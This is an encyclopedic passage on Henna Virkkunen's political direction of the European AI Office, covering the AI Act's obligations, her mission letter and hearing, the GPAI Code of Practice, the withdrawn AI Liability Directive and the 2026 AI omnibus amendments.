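# Henna Virkkunen's political direction of the European AI Office

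## The AI Office and its political leadership before December 2024

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that helps apply the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models. It belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Its political head since 1 December 2024 has been Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She is a centre-right Finn who had spent ten years in the European Parliament and had earlier run Finland's education, public administration and transport ministries. Any judgement of her own influence on the Office has to take into account that she inherited an office six months old and a law whose duties did not yet apply, and that the Commission's President, Ursula von der Leyen, had given her written instructions.

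### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a few practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and imposes light obligations or none on most AI systems. Its heavier obligations apply to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

An AI system is high-risk if it is used in one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing. It is also high-risk if it forms part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and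 secure enough for its purpose, and the provider must assess all this before putting the system on the market. National authorities enforce most of these rules. Companies can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies were still drafting at the Commission's request in late 2024.

A GPAI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Its provider must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers of these models must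 test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. In autumn 2024, independent experts began drafting a voluntary code of practice to explain how providers could meet these obligations.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to change or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

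| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; the duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems; the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex I products; deadline for GPAI models already on sale before August 2025 |

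The duties therefore applied to GPAI providers for a year before the Commission could fine them. The AI omnibus later changed the dates for high-risk systems.

### The Office and its chain of command

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) dates the inauguration to 29 May and names most of the first managers. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CNECT, took charge of the regulatory unit. Other units dealt with robotics, innovation policy and the "societal benefits" of AI, so the Office had at least as many units promoting AI as regulating it.

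Sioli's job has the same mixture. According to IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits, she is responsible for implementing the AI Act and also for the EU's AI strategy, AI research and innovation in healthcare, robotics and manufacturing. The biography is undated but mentions the AI Continent Action Plan, so it dates from April 2025 or later. Her superior, Roberto Viola, has been director-general of DG CNECT since 2015. Radiocor's *Tlc*, an Italian agency report, still gave him that title on 1 October 2026. Both officials served under Breton and Vestager as well as Virkkunen, so much of what looks like political continuity may come from them.

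The director-general answers to the Commissioner, who sits in the College, the 27 Commissioners acting together. A Commissioner can set the service's priorities, press for staff, decide which drafts go forward and when, and speak for the policy in public. The College must approve proposals for new laws. It must also approve formal acts with legal force, such as a fine on a model provider, unless it has delegated that power to a single Commissioner or a director-general. The President also has influence, because she assigns the portfolios, sets the political guidelines and can ask a Commissioner to resign.

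The Office has no legal personality and takes no decisions in its own name. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 provided for an AI Office that would be an independent body of the Union, but the final law kept the powers inside the Commission. The law requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" but sets no matching rule for the Office.

There are decent reasons for putting the Office inside the Commission rather than in a new agency. The EU treaties, as the Court of Justice reads them, limit how much discretion legislators can give an agency, and a new one would have needed years to hire staff and become established. The Commission already enforced competition law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, against the same large companies. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, Parliament can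 dismiss them as a body, and the Court can cancel or reduce the fines they impose. The AI Act also gives a panel of independent scientists the right to alert the Office to dangerous models.

Critics of the design point to the Commission's other jobs. It negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading GPAI providers have their headquarters; it wants European firms to catch up in AI; and it alone can propose amendments to the law it enforces. An official who finds a breach has to refer the case to politicians who are also responsible for these matters. The Commission's long record in competition cases only partly answers the objection, because its competition department does not have the task of building up a European industry in the markets it polices, while the AI Office does. The structure makes enforcement depend more on the will of the Commissioner and the President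 than it would at a separate regulator, though this does not prove that enforcement will be weak.

### Breton and Vestager, 2021 to 2024

Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton shared responsibility for AI policy in the first von der Leyen Commission. Vestager, a Danish liberal, was Executive Vice-President for digital policy and also ran competition policy. Breton, a French former technology executive, was Commissioner for the internal market and oversaw DG CNECT. They presented the Commission's proposal for the AI Act together in April 2021. The proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, mainly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

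Both Commissioners sought voluntary arrangements before the law applied. In May 2023 Breton agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to work on an "AI Pact", under which companies would follow the coming rules early. A week later, at a meeting with the US government in Luleå, Sweden, Vestager announced a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, arguing that legislation would take years to have an effect. Neither presented these arrangements as a replacement for the law.

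That distinction mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls GPAI models) should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Breton still wanted binding duties for the most powerful models and said that Mistral, the French start-up lobbying for lighter rules, was defending its business and not the general interest. The deal that Parliament and the member states reached in December 2023 imposed binding duties but made a code of practice one way of meeting them. French President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent. Vestager replied that the law would help innovation by giving companies legal certainty, an argument Virkkunen made to Parliament a year later.

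The earlier leadership promoted investment in AI as well as regulation. The Commission's decision to found the AI Office was part of an "AI innovation package" of 24 January 2024. In the same package, the Commission proposed to open Europe's public supercomputers to AI start-ups through "AI Factories", centres that combine computing power, data and technical help, and it expected about €4 billion of public and private investment in generative AI by 2027. Virkkunen inherited the AI Factories, which became her best-known early initiative. When she came before Parliament in November 2024, governments had already submitted the first seven bids to host them, with 15 member states taking part.

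The leadership's style did change. Breton sought public quarrels with technology companies. In August 2024 he warned Elon Musk, the owner of the platform X, about "harmful content" ahead of Musk's interview with Donald Trump. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, critics saw the warning as an attack on free speech. Breton resigned on 16 September 2024. CEPA reports that he alleged in his resignation letter that von der Leyen had asked Macron for another French candidate and had made it known that France would get only a minor portfolio if he stayed. Stéphane Séjourné, the French foreign minister, replaced him as nominee and received the industrial strategy portfolio. Vestager looked after Breton's portfolio until the old Commission left office.

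### The mission letter

Von der Leyen announced her new team the day after Breton's resignation. Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* compared Virkkunen's role to the former Vestager and Breton portfolios. The likeness is loose because competition policy went to Teresa Ribera of Spain and industry to Séjourné, while Virkkunen gained oversight of work on borders, migration, internal security, defence and the rule of law.

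Each nominee received a mission letter listing tasks from the President. In Virkkunen's letter, dated 17 September (European Commission, 2024), von der Leyen asked her to lead work on "boosting Artificial Intelligence innovation, making it safer and more trustworthy". The concrete tasks under that heading all concern innovation rather than safety or trustworthiness. Virkkunen was to give AI start-ups and industry access to supercomputers through the AI Factories within 100 days. She was also to write an Apply AI Strategy to spread the use of AI in industry and public services, and to help found a European AI Research Council.

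Von der Leyen named neither the AI Act nor the AI Office in the letter. She came closest when she told Virkkunen to ensure the "timely and predictable implementation" of the "European Digital Rulebook", a collective name for the EU's digital laws. Virkkunen was to prioritise guidance and standards that make compliance easier, and to assess within a year whether the enlarged body of digital law suited small and medium-sized companies. For the DSA and its sister law for dominant platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), von der Leyen asked for "rapid and effective enforcement actions". Virkkunen could infer that the President wanted vigorous enforcement on platforms and predictability on AI. The contrast may partly reflect timing, since the DSA and DMA already applied, whereas the Commission could not penalise a GPAI provider before August 2026.

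The President's simplification demands were in the general part of the letter, which applied to every Commissioner. She told Commissioners to cut companies' reporting duties by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms, to "stress test" existing EU law for overlaps, and to hold two dialogues a year with the companies that have to comply. She also wrote to Virkkunen, "You will work under my guidance on all of the above issues", and asked for a progress meeting every six months.

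In *Mission Letters*, a review for the Centre for European Policy in Germany, Eckhardt, Hoffmann and colleagues said that many of the digital tasks should have been more ambitious and better structured.

Virkkunen's page on the European Commission website lists a mission letter dated 1 December 2024, the day she took office. Her priorities seem to have stayed the same. In a progress report to the Commission's partner institutions on the first seven months of 2025, she cited the letter and again listed "timely and predictable implementation" of the rulebook, mentioning enforcement only for the DSA and DMA. The AI Act is also missing from *Henna Virkkunen*, the Commission's official summary of her duties.

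### The written answers and the hearing

Before Parliament votes on a new Commission, its committees question each nominee, first in writing. Virkkunen's replies were published on 23 October 2024, and Agence Europe summarised them under the headline *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness* (2024). She was more explicit about the AI Act than von der Leyen had been. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, the committees asked how she would reconcile the push for AI with safety. Virkkunen replied that "trust and excellence in AI are two sides of the same coin". She argued that the Act provided the guardrails, and that its exemptions for research and its "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can try out systems under supervision, left room to innovate.

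Two other passages, on standards and the GPAI Code, look more important in hindsight. Virkkunen wrote that there was "no time to lose" on standards and that she would examine how the Commission could deliver them, preferably within the existing system. She had identified the weak point in the high-risk timetable a year before it became a political dispute. She mentioned the GPAI Code only in her answer on copyright, as the process that would put the Act's transparency rules into practice, and did not discuss what it should require on systemic risk.

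Virkkunen's confirmation hearing took place on the evening of 12 November 2024, a week after Trump's re-election. In her opening statement, she promised that the AI Act would be "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation" (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen*, 2024). The Parliament's press summary, *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen* (2024), mentions the swift implementation but not innovation. When Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, asked where she would remove overlaps, Virkkunen named telecoms and cybersecurity as the first candidates and did not propose to reopen the AI Act. She also undertook to list every reporting obligation in digital law on her first day and to return after a year with a "fitness check" of the rules, which members could cite as signs of a deregulation agenda.

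The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) welcomed a "shift in tone" because Virkkunen had acknowledged that most uses of AI pose no risk to citizens. Although the tone may have been new, Breton and Vestager's 2021 proposal rested on the same premise, and the Commission had said so when it presented the proposal.

Little of the hearing concerned the AI Office. Asked about resources for enforcing the platform laws, Virkkunen volunteered that the Office had 70 staff and should have 130 the following year. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, asked the only direct question about the Office, which was whether she would work with Parliament to ensure that it enforced the AI Act effectively and transparently. She replied that the Office was preparing guidelines on the banned practices, repeated her encouragement to use AI, and offered to cooperate with Parliament's working group on the Act.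 She did not say how the Office would use its powers over model providers, and nobody raised the GPAI Code, although its first draft came out two days later.

American companies took up far more of the evening. Members from several groups asked whether Virkkunen would enforce the DSA under pressure from Washington, citing remarks by the incoming Vice-President, JD Vance, that linked US support for NATO to Europe's treatment of Musk's platform. She answered each time that the same rules applied to everyone doing business in Europe. Hanna Gedin, of the Swedish Left, wanted a guarantee, and Virkkunen told her that she would "fully enforce" both platform laws. Virginie Joron, of the Patriots group, pressed from the other side, asking whether Breton's "harassment" of Musk was over. Virkkunen responded by defending free speech.

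Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* concluded that she had struggled to reassure members and had sidestepped the case of X. The transcript supports the second point more than the first. Virkkunen plainly committed herself to the principle several times, but would not say what she would do about any particular company or threat. The questions were about platforms, but they are also relevant to the AI Office because Google and Meta also make general-purpose models, and Musk then owned xAI, which developed such models.

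Arno Bausemer, a German member of the far-right ESN group, asked Virkkunen where she would depart from President von der Leyen's guidelines. She mentioned no differences and said that the College would make its decisions together.

Parliament's political groups delayed the approval of all the vice-presidents for a week while they bargained over them as a package. Budka and Cavazzini (2024), the chairs of the two lead committees, reported on 20 November that group coordinators representing at least two thirds of the members had found Virkkunen qualified. The full Parliament elected the Commission on 27 November, and it took office on 1 December.

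## December 2024 to August 2025: AI investment and the Code of Practice

Virkkunen's first announcements on AI were about computing power, for which von der Leyen's mission letter had set a 100-day deadline. The rules for GPAI models were developed over the same months, in a drafting process that the previous Commission had started. By the summer of 2025 she was defending both the resulting Code of Practice and the start date of the duties underlying it.

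### AI Factories and the Paris summit

In December 2024 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, chose seven consortia to run the first AI Factories. The European Commission's *Seven consortia selected to establish AI factories which will boost AI innovation* lists hosts from Barcelona to Kajaani in Finland. "Now we are ready to lead with the right infrastructure," Virkkunen said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe Selects Sites for Seven AI Factories*. EuroHPC chose six more factories in March 2025, from a later round.

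Von der Leyen increased the planned investment at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, where she launched an initiative called InvestAI. Its main new element was a fund for "gigafactories", sites for training the largest models, each with about four times as many chips as the biggest AI Factory.

| Announced | Programme | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First AI Factories | €1.5 billion, half from the EU | 7 sites, set up in 2025 and 2026 |
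| February 2025 | InvestAI as a whole | €200 billion | Public and private investment in AI |
| February 2025 | Gigafactories, within InvestAI | €20 billion | 4 sites (up to 5 in the April plan), about 100,000 chips each |
| April 2025 | All AI Factories and EU supercomputers, 2021 to 2027 | €10 billion | 13 AI Factories |

Little of the €200 billion was new public money. *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* (Bortoletto, 2025) reported that investors and companies had pledged €150 billion and that Brussels was to mobilise the other €50 billion. The European Commission's initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes, according to its *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

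At the Paris summit, Virkkunen promised to apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" manner and complained of "too much regulatory overlap", as Bortoletto reported. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

The AI Office had a small part in these announcements. EuroHPC selected the AI Factories and was to buy their computers. At the summit, the Office coordinated two sessions on Virkkunen's schedule, one about AI Factories and one about the GPAI Code. *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit to advance trustworthy AI* (2025), the European Commission's preview of her visit, states that the Code "does not add any new obligations" to those in the AI Act.

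### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025 and listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation in national courts. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the official reason as "no foreseeable agreement".

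Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported that Virkkunen had "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal, and that Michael McGrath, the Commissioner responsible for the file, had not fully committed to defending the proposal. No other AI decision of these months is linked to her as directly, although the link rests on one journalist's account. Vance's speech is a less convincing explanation. US opposition may have played a part, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), but the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

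On 9 April, Virkkunen defended the scrapping of the proposed AI Liability Directive before Parliament's Legal Affairs committee. *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that she argued the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states implement directives in different ways. She preferred regulations, which apply directly in every member state. She also said, "We need to fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules". Her objection to directives was an argument for proposing a liability regulation instead, which the Commission did not do. Only her wish to see the AI Act working first explains why the Commission offered no replacement.

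Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive and a member of Virkkunen's own centre-right group, had already called the plan a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025). He told her in April that a true digital single market needed liability rules in any case. The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky was "very puzzled" by her reasons. Other members supported her. The German liberal Svenja Hahn thought product liability law and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim, and Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting another committee's opinion, had called the directive "premature and unnecessary". Parliament's division gives the official reason some support. Consumer and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen that week, asking for new rules to fill "legal gaps".

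The withdrawal gave the AI Office no new work, since national courts would have applied the directive.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

On the day of that hearing, Virkkunen presented the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which combined the AI Factories and gigafactories with measures on data, skills and the use of AI. The Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through a new law to speed up permits, which often took more than four years. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by 2024, and the Apply AI Strategy was meant to raise that share. The Commission also planned to offer close to €700 million for generative AI projects in fields such as health and robotics.

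The plan gave the AI Office work as an adviser. In July 2025 the Office was to open an AI Act Service Desk, where a dedicated team would answer companies' questions free of charge. The Commission also intended it to set up an observatory to follow developments in AI. Neither task involved supervising model providers. *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called the plan a step in the right direction but described the Commission's commitment to enforcement as "uncertain".

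The Commission took two positions on the AI Act that are hard to reconcile. It wrote that the EU should in principle gain experience with the Act before considering any new legislation on AI. But it also opened a consultation that included "possible simplification of the AI Act", and Virkkunen told the Legal Affairs committee that the answers were already feeding into a proposal. *Virkkunen's AI Act simplification initiative*, an article from the civil society project CADE, reports that after presenting the plan she said she was "very committed to the principles" of the Act but was looking for reporting duties to cut, and added, "I don't see that it's harming anyone."

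Frederico Oliveira da Silva of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought it would harm the EU's credibility with consumers, and wanted the Commission to focus on legal stability and implementation. The objection is fair, because Virkkunen treated the lack of experience with the AI Act as a reason not to add liability rules but was still open to changing the Act itself. Some duplicated duties may be obvious before a law applies, but in April the Commission had not said which ones it meant.

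### Drafting the Code

The AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice for GPAI models. In September 2024, under the previous leadership, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code of Practice. They led four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups submitted comments.

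The first draft came out in November 2024, before Virkkunen took office, and the second in December. Participants had until 15 January to comment on the second, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. On 17 February Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and former lead negotiator for Parliament on the AI Act, briefed a committee on the draft's weaknesses. *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025), from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO), reported that the draft had a clearer list of systemic risks but did not require providers to assess their models' effects on fundamental rights or the environment. Three days after the briefing, Euronews' *AI Act* page reported that drafting would take at least another month because the experts wanted more time to incorporate industry's comments.

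In a *Financial Times* interview, which *Europe relaxes AI regulation in bid to keep up with US* (2025) summarised on 14 February, Virkkunen said that Brussels had to ensure "that we are not creating more reporting obligations for our companies". She therefore expected the Code to limit reporting to what the AI Act already required. She denied that American pressure was behind this, saying that the EU was cutting red tape to become more competitive.

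The third draft followed in March. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see more flexibility in EU code of practice*, reported that it was less prescriptive and focused more on outcomes. The experts had shortened the list of risks, weakened whistleblower protection and clarified when a provider would need outside evaluators. Twelve European digital industry associations called the new version "encouraging - but still insufficient" and still found its reporting duties too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

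In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), eight people who had negotiated the AI Act, from four political groups and the Spanish government, objected that the draft Code was too weak. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models carry systemic risk with the list of harms that the models' providers must assess. A model may fall under the rules because it is unusually capable, but its provider must also consider harms such as discrimination or election manipulation, which can result from wide use alone. They asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not reflect this.

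The drafters missed the AI Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for the Code. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributed the delay partly to growing criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused these companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of the other participants.

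Virkkunen visited the United States that month. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings* lists planned meetings with the chief executives of Apple, Google, Anthropic and Meta but does not mention the Code, so any claim that the trip influenced the text would be speculation. She told an audience at Stanford University that regulation gives innovators and investors the legal certainty they need to take risks, in answer to the common claim that "regulation kills innovation". According to Stanford HAI's *Europe's Innovation Pivot* (2025), she also repeated her promise to implement the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly manner".

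### The final Code and its signatories

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the GPAI duties were to start. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the one on safety and security is only for the few that make the most advanced models.

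Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form about its model and gives the authorities information from it when they make a reasoned request. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The copyright chapter commits a provider to having a copyright policy and staff responsible for it. The provider's web crawlers, the programs that collect training data, must not bypass paywalls or visit sites known for piracy.

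The safety and security chapter is the most demanding. A provider must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, estimate when its models may reach higher levels, and set out how it will reduce the risks and protect the models. It must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

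Signing the Code is voluntary, and Virkkunen presented it as convenient for companies. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes her as saying on the day of publication, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." She invited all providers to sign, saying the Code offered "a clear, collaborative route to compliance".

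Providers that sign the Code of Practice can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code. The European Commission would focus its enforcement for signatories on checking that they follow it, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that they meet them. Signing therefore does not give providers immunity, but it offers them predictability and less paperwork.

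On 1 August the Commission announced the first 26 companies to sign the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta still had not signed a year later.

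Meta's refusal to sign was in line with the position of CCIA Europe, a lobby group that called the final text too prescriptive and said it went beyond the AI Act. Google signed, although its parent company, like Meta, belongs to the group.

Benifei told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Because providers had won concessions too, he saw "no excuse not to uphold the Code". But he also joined Voss, Lagodinsky, Michael McNamara and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes. They said the changes had removed elements on public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also wrote that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes.

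It is hard to establish whether Virkkunen's political direction caused any of the changes. The final Code fits what she told the *Financial Times* in February. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the drafters describe it as a guide to existing duties "without creating new ones". But a voluntary code cannot add legal duties, and Commission officials had said so before the interview appeared. The extra month in February gave the experts time to deal with industry's comments. According to Benifei, the second draft already had the gap on fundamental rights, and the experts finished that draft within three weeks of Virkkunen taking office.

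The alleged July changes are better evidence of political influence because the members blamed the Commission directly, though they did not say that Virkkunen had ordered the changes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) described the Code's political situation as "challenging" because the Code was meant to clarify an existing law while the Commission wanted to cut red tape. The most likely explanation is that Virkkunen influenced the drafting by making her expectations known, while companies pressed for the same result.

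### The timetable

On 26 May a Commission spokesperson, rather than Virkkunen herself, said that "all options" were open for the AI Act in the coming digital simplification package, which later included the AI omnibus (Table.Briefings, *Commission on the AI Act*, 2025). The spokesperson added that the GPAI duties would start on 2 August as planned.

EU digital ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June and discussed delaying parts of the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reported that Poland, which was chairing, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism to postpone parts that did not yet apply. The Czech Republic wanted to postpone all of those parts by two years. Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but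 rejected deregulation, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks".

Virkkunen did not commit herself, but said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also warned that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process, although her own statement was bound to encourage more such talk. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, described the Commission as "heavily divided" in IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

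The missing standards were mainly a problem for high-risk systems, whose rules were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest, but companies also asked for relief from the GPAI duties. On 27 June Google's representatives asked a member of Virkkunen's private office about grace periods, because the Code and the AI Office's guidelines would appear only days before the duties began. *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* (Kroet, 2025) reported on 2 July that the Commission was considering one for companies that signed. The AI Office held a workshop that day to persuade companies to sign. A day later 46 chief executives, from companies including Airbus and Mistral, called in a letter for a two-year pause.

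On 3 July a spokesperson told Reuters reporter Chee (2025) that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate on the AI Act, was discussing whether to apply the Code only from the end of 2025. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory described large technology companies' lobbying strategy as "delay, pause, deregulate". That week Virkkunen said a decision on postponing parts of the AI Act would come by late August, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*.

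On 4 July another Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period, saying "there is no stop the clock". IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that he nevertheless accepted that the voluntary Code might take effect later. His denial was probably about the legal deadlines then in force, since Virkkunen had just promised a decision on whether to change some of them.

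The GPAI duties started to apply on 2 August 2025, on the date in the AI Act. The dates for high-risk systems remained open.

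## September 2025 to July 2026: amending the AI Act before it fully applied

Virkkunen had promised a decision on postponement by the end of August 2025, but none came. In November the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules and softened several other duties, but also gave the AI Office many more products to supervise.

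### Virkkunen's position on delay

Calls for a pause grew in September 2025. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written a report on competitiveness for the Commission, said the Commission should consider a pause because the risks of AI were unknown. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that on 22 September Yvo Volman, DG CNECT's director for data, told Parliament's civil liberties committee that an overall moratorium was "not on the table". He would not say whether that also excluded a partial pause. IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* cites a Politico report that the Commission was considering a pause of six or 12 months for the high-risk rules.

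Virkkunen's own position became public the next day, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that she opposed delaying the original timetable. But she said the standards had to be ready in time and the national authorities in place.

Virkkunen faced opposing views on whether to delay the Act. In a letter dated 23 September, 31 NGOs asked her not to postpone any of the Act's implementation, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. A week later Teresa Ribera, the Commissioner for competition, said she did not support "stopping the clock" (CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*). Denmark, which chaired the Council of member states that autumn, wanted a pause because companies had no standards to follow, and its minister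 asked "what's the point?" if they couldn't comply (Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

By 7 November the Commission was openly considering changes. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states" and had not yet decided (Bloomberg Government, *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package*, 2025). Four days later, in an interview at a technology conference in Lisbon, Virkkunen announced "targeted amendments". She would not say whether they included a pause, but asked how the Commission could support industry "when we don't have the standards in place" (Kroet, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, 12 November 2025). The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November.

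On the high-risk dates, the evidence suggests that between September and November Virkkunen applied a condition she had set from the start, rather than changing her mind. She had said in June that postponement was possible if the standards were late, and she repeated the condition in September. Kroet had reported in April that CEN-CENELEC, the bodies drafting the standards, expected to finish in 2026 instead of August 2025. Many member states had also missed the August deadline for naming their authorities. An association of the independent bodies that check certain AI systems before sale said that nobody could approve such bodies without those authorities (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

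The case for a reversal rests on timing. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the standards needed to be ready a year before the rules applied, which meant August 2025. That condition had already failed when she spoke against a delay in September, and the slippage had been public for five months. Her September statement therefore committed her to very little. The Commission could also have acted itself, because the AI Act allows it to write "common specifications" when standards are late.

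The omnibus also went beyond the problem of missing standards. The Commission proposed to lift companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025 and needs no technical standard. Virkkunen gave a broader reason when she presented the package, calling it "the EU's answer to calls to reduce burdens on our businesses" (Cleary Gottlieb's *Reset or rollback* (2025)). Her condition led to the delay, but much of the rest of the package came from the simplification programme.

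### What the omnibus changed

The table compares the original Act with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) and the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| | Original AI Act | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III areas | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission declares standards or other support ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
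| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that declaration; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for those systems |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge | The Commission and member states encourage companies to do so | Companies must take supporting measures but need not guarantee any level |
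| Small and mid-sized firms | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms | Same relief for "small mid-caps"; simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized firms | Largely as proposed, but small mid-caps get no lower maximum for prohibited practices |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | May supervise systems built on the provider's own GPAI model | Sole supervisor of those systems and of AI in very large platforms and search engines | Same, with exceptions; the law itself lists the powers |

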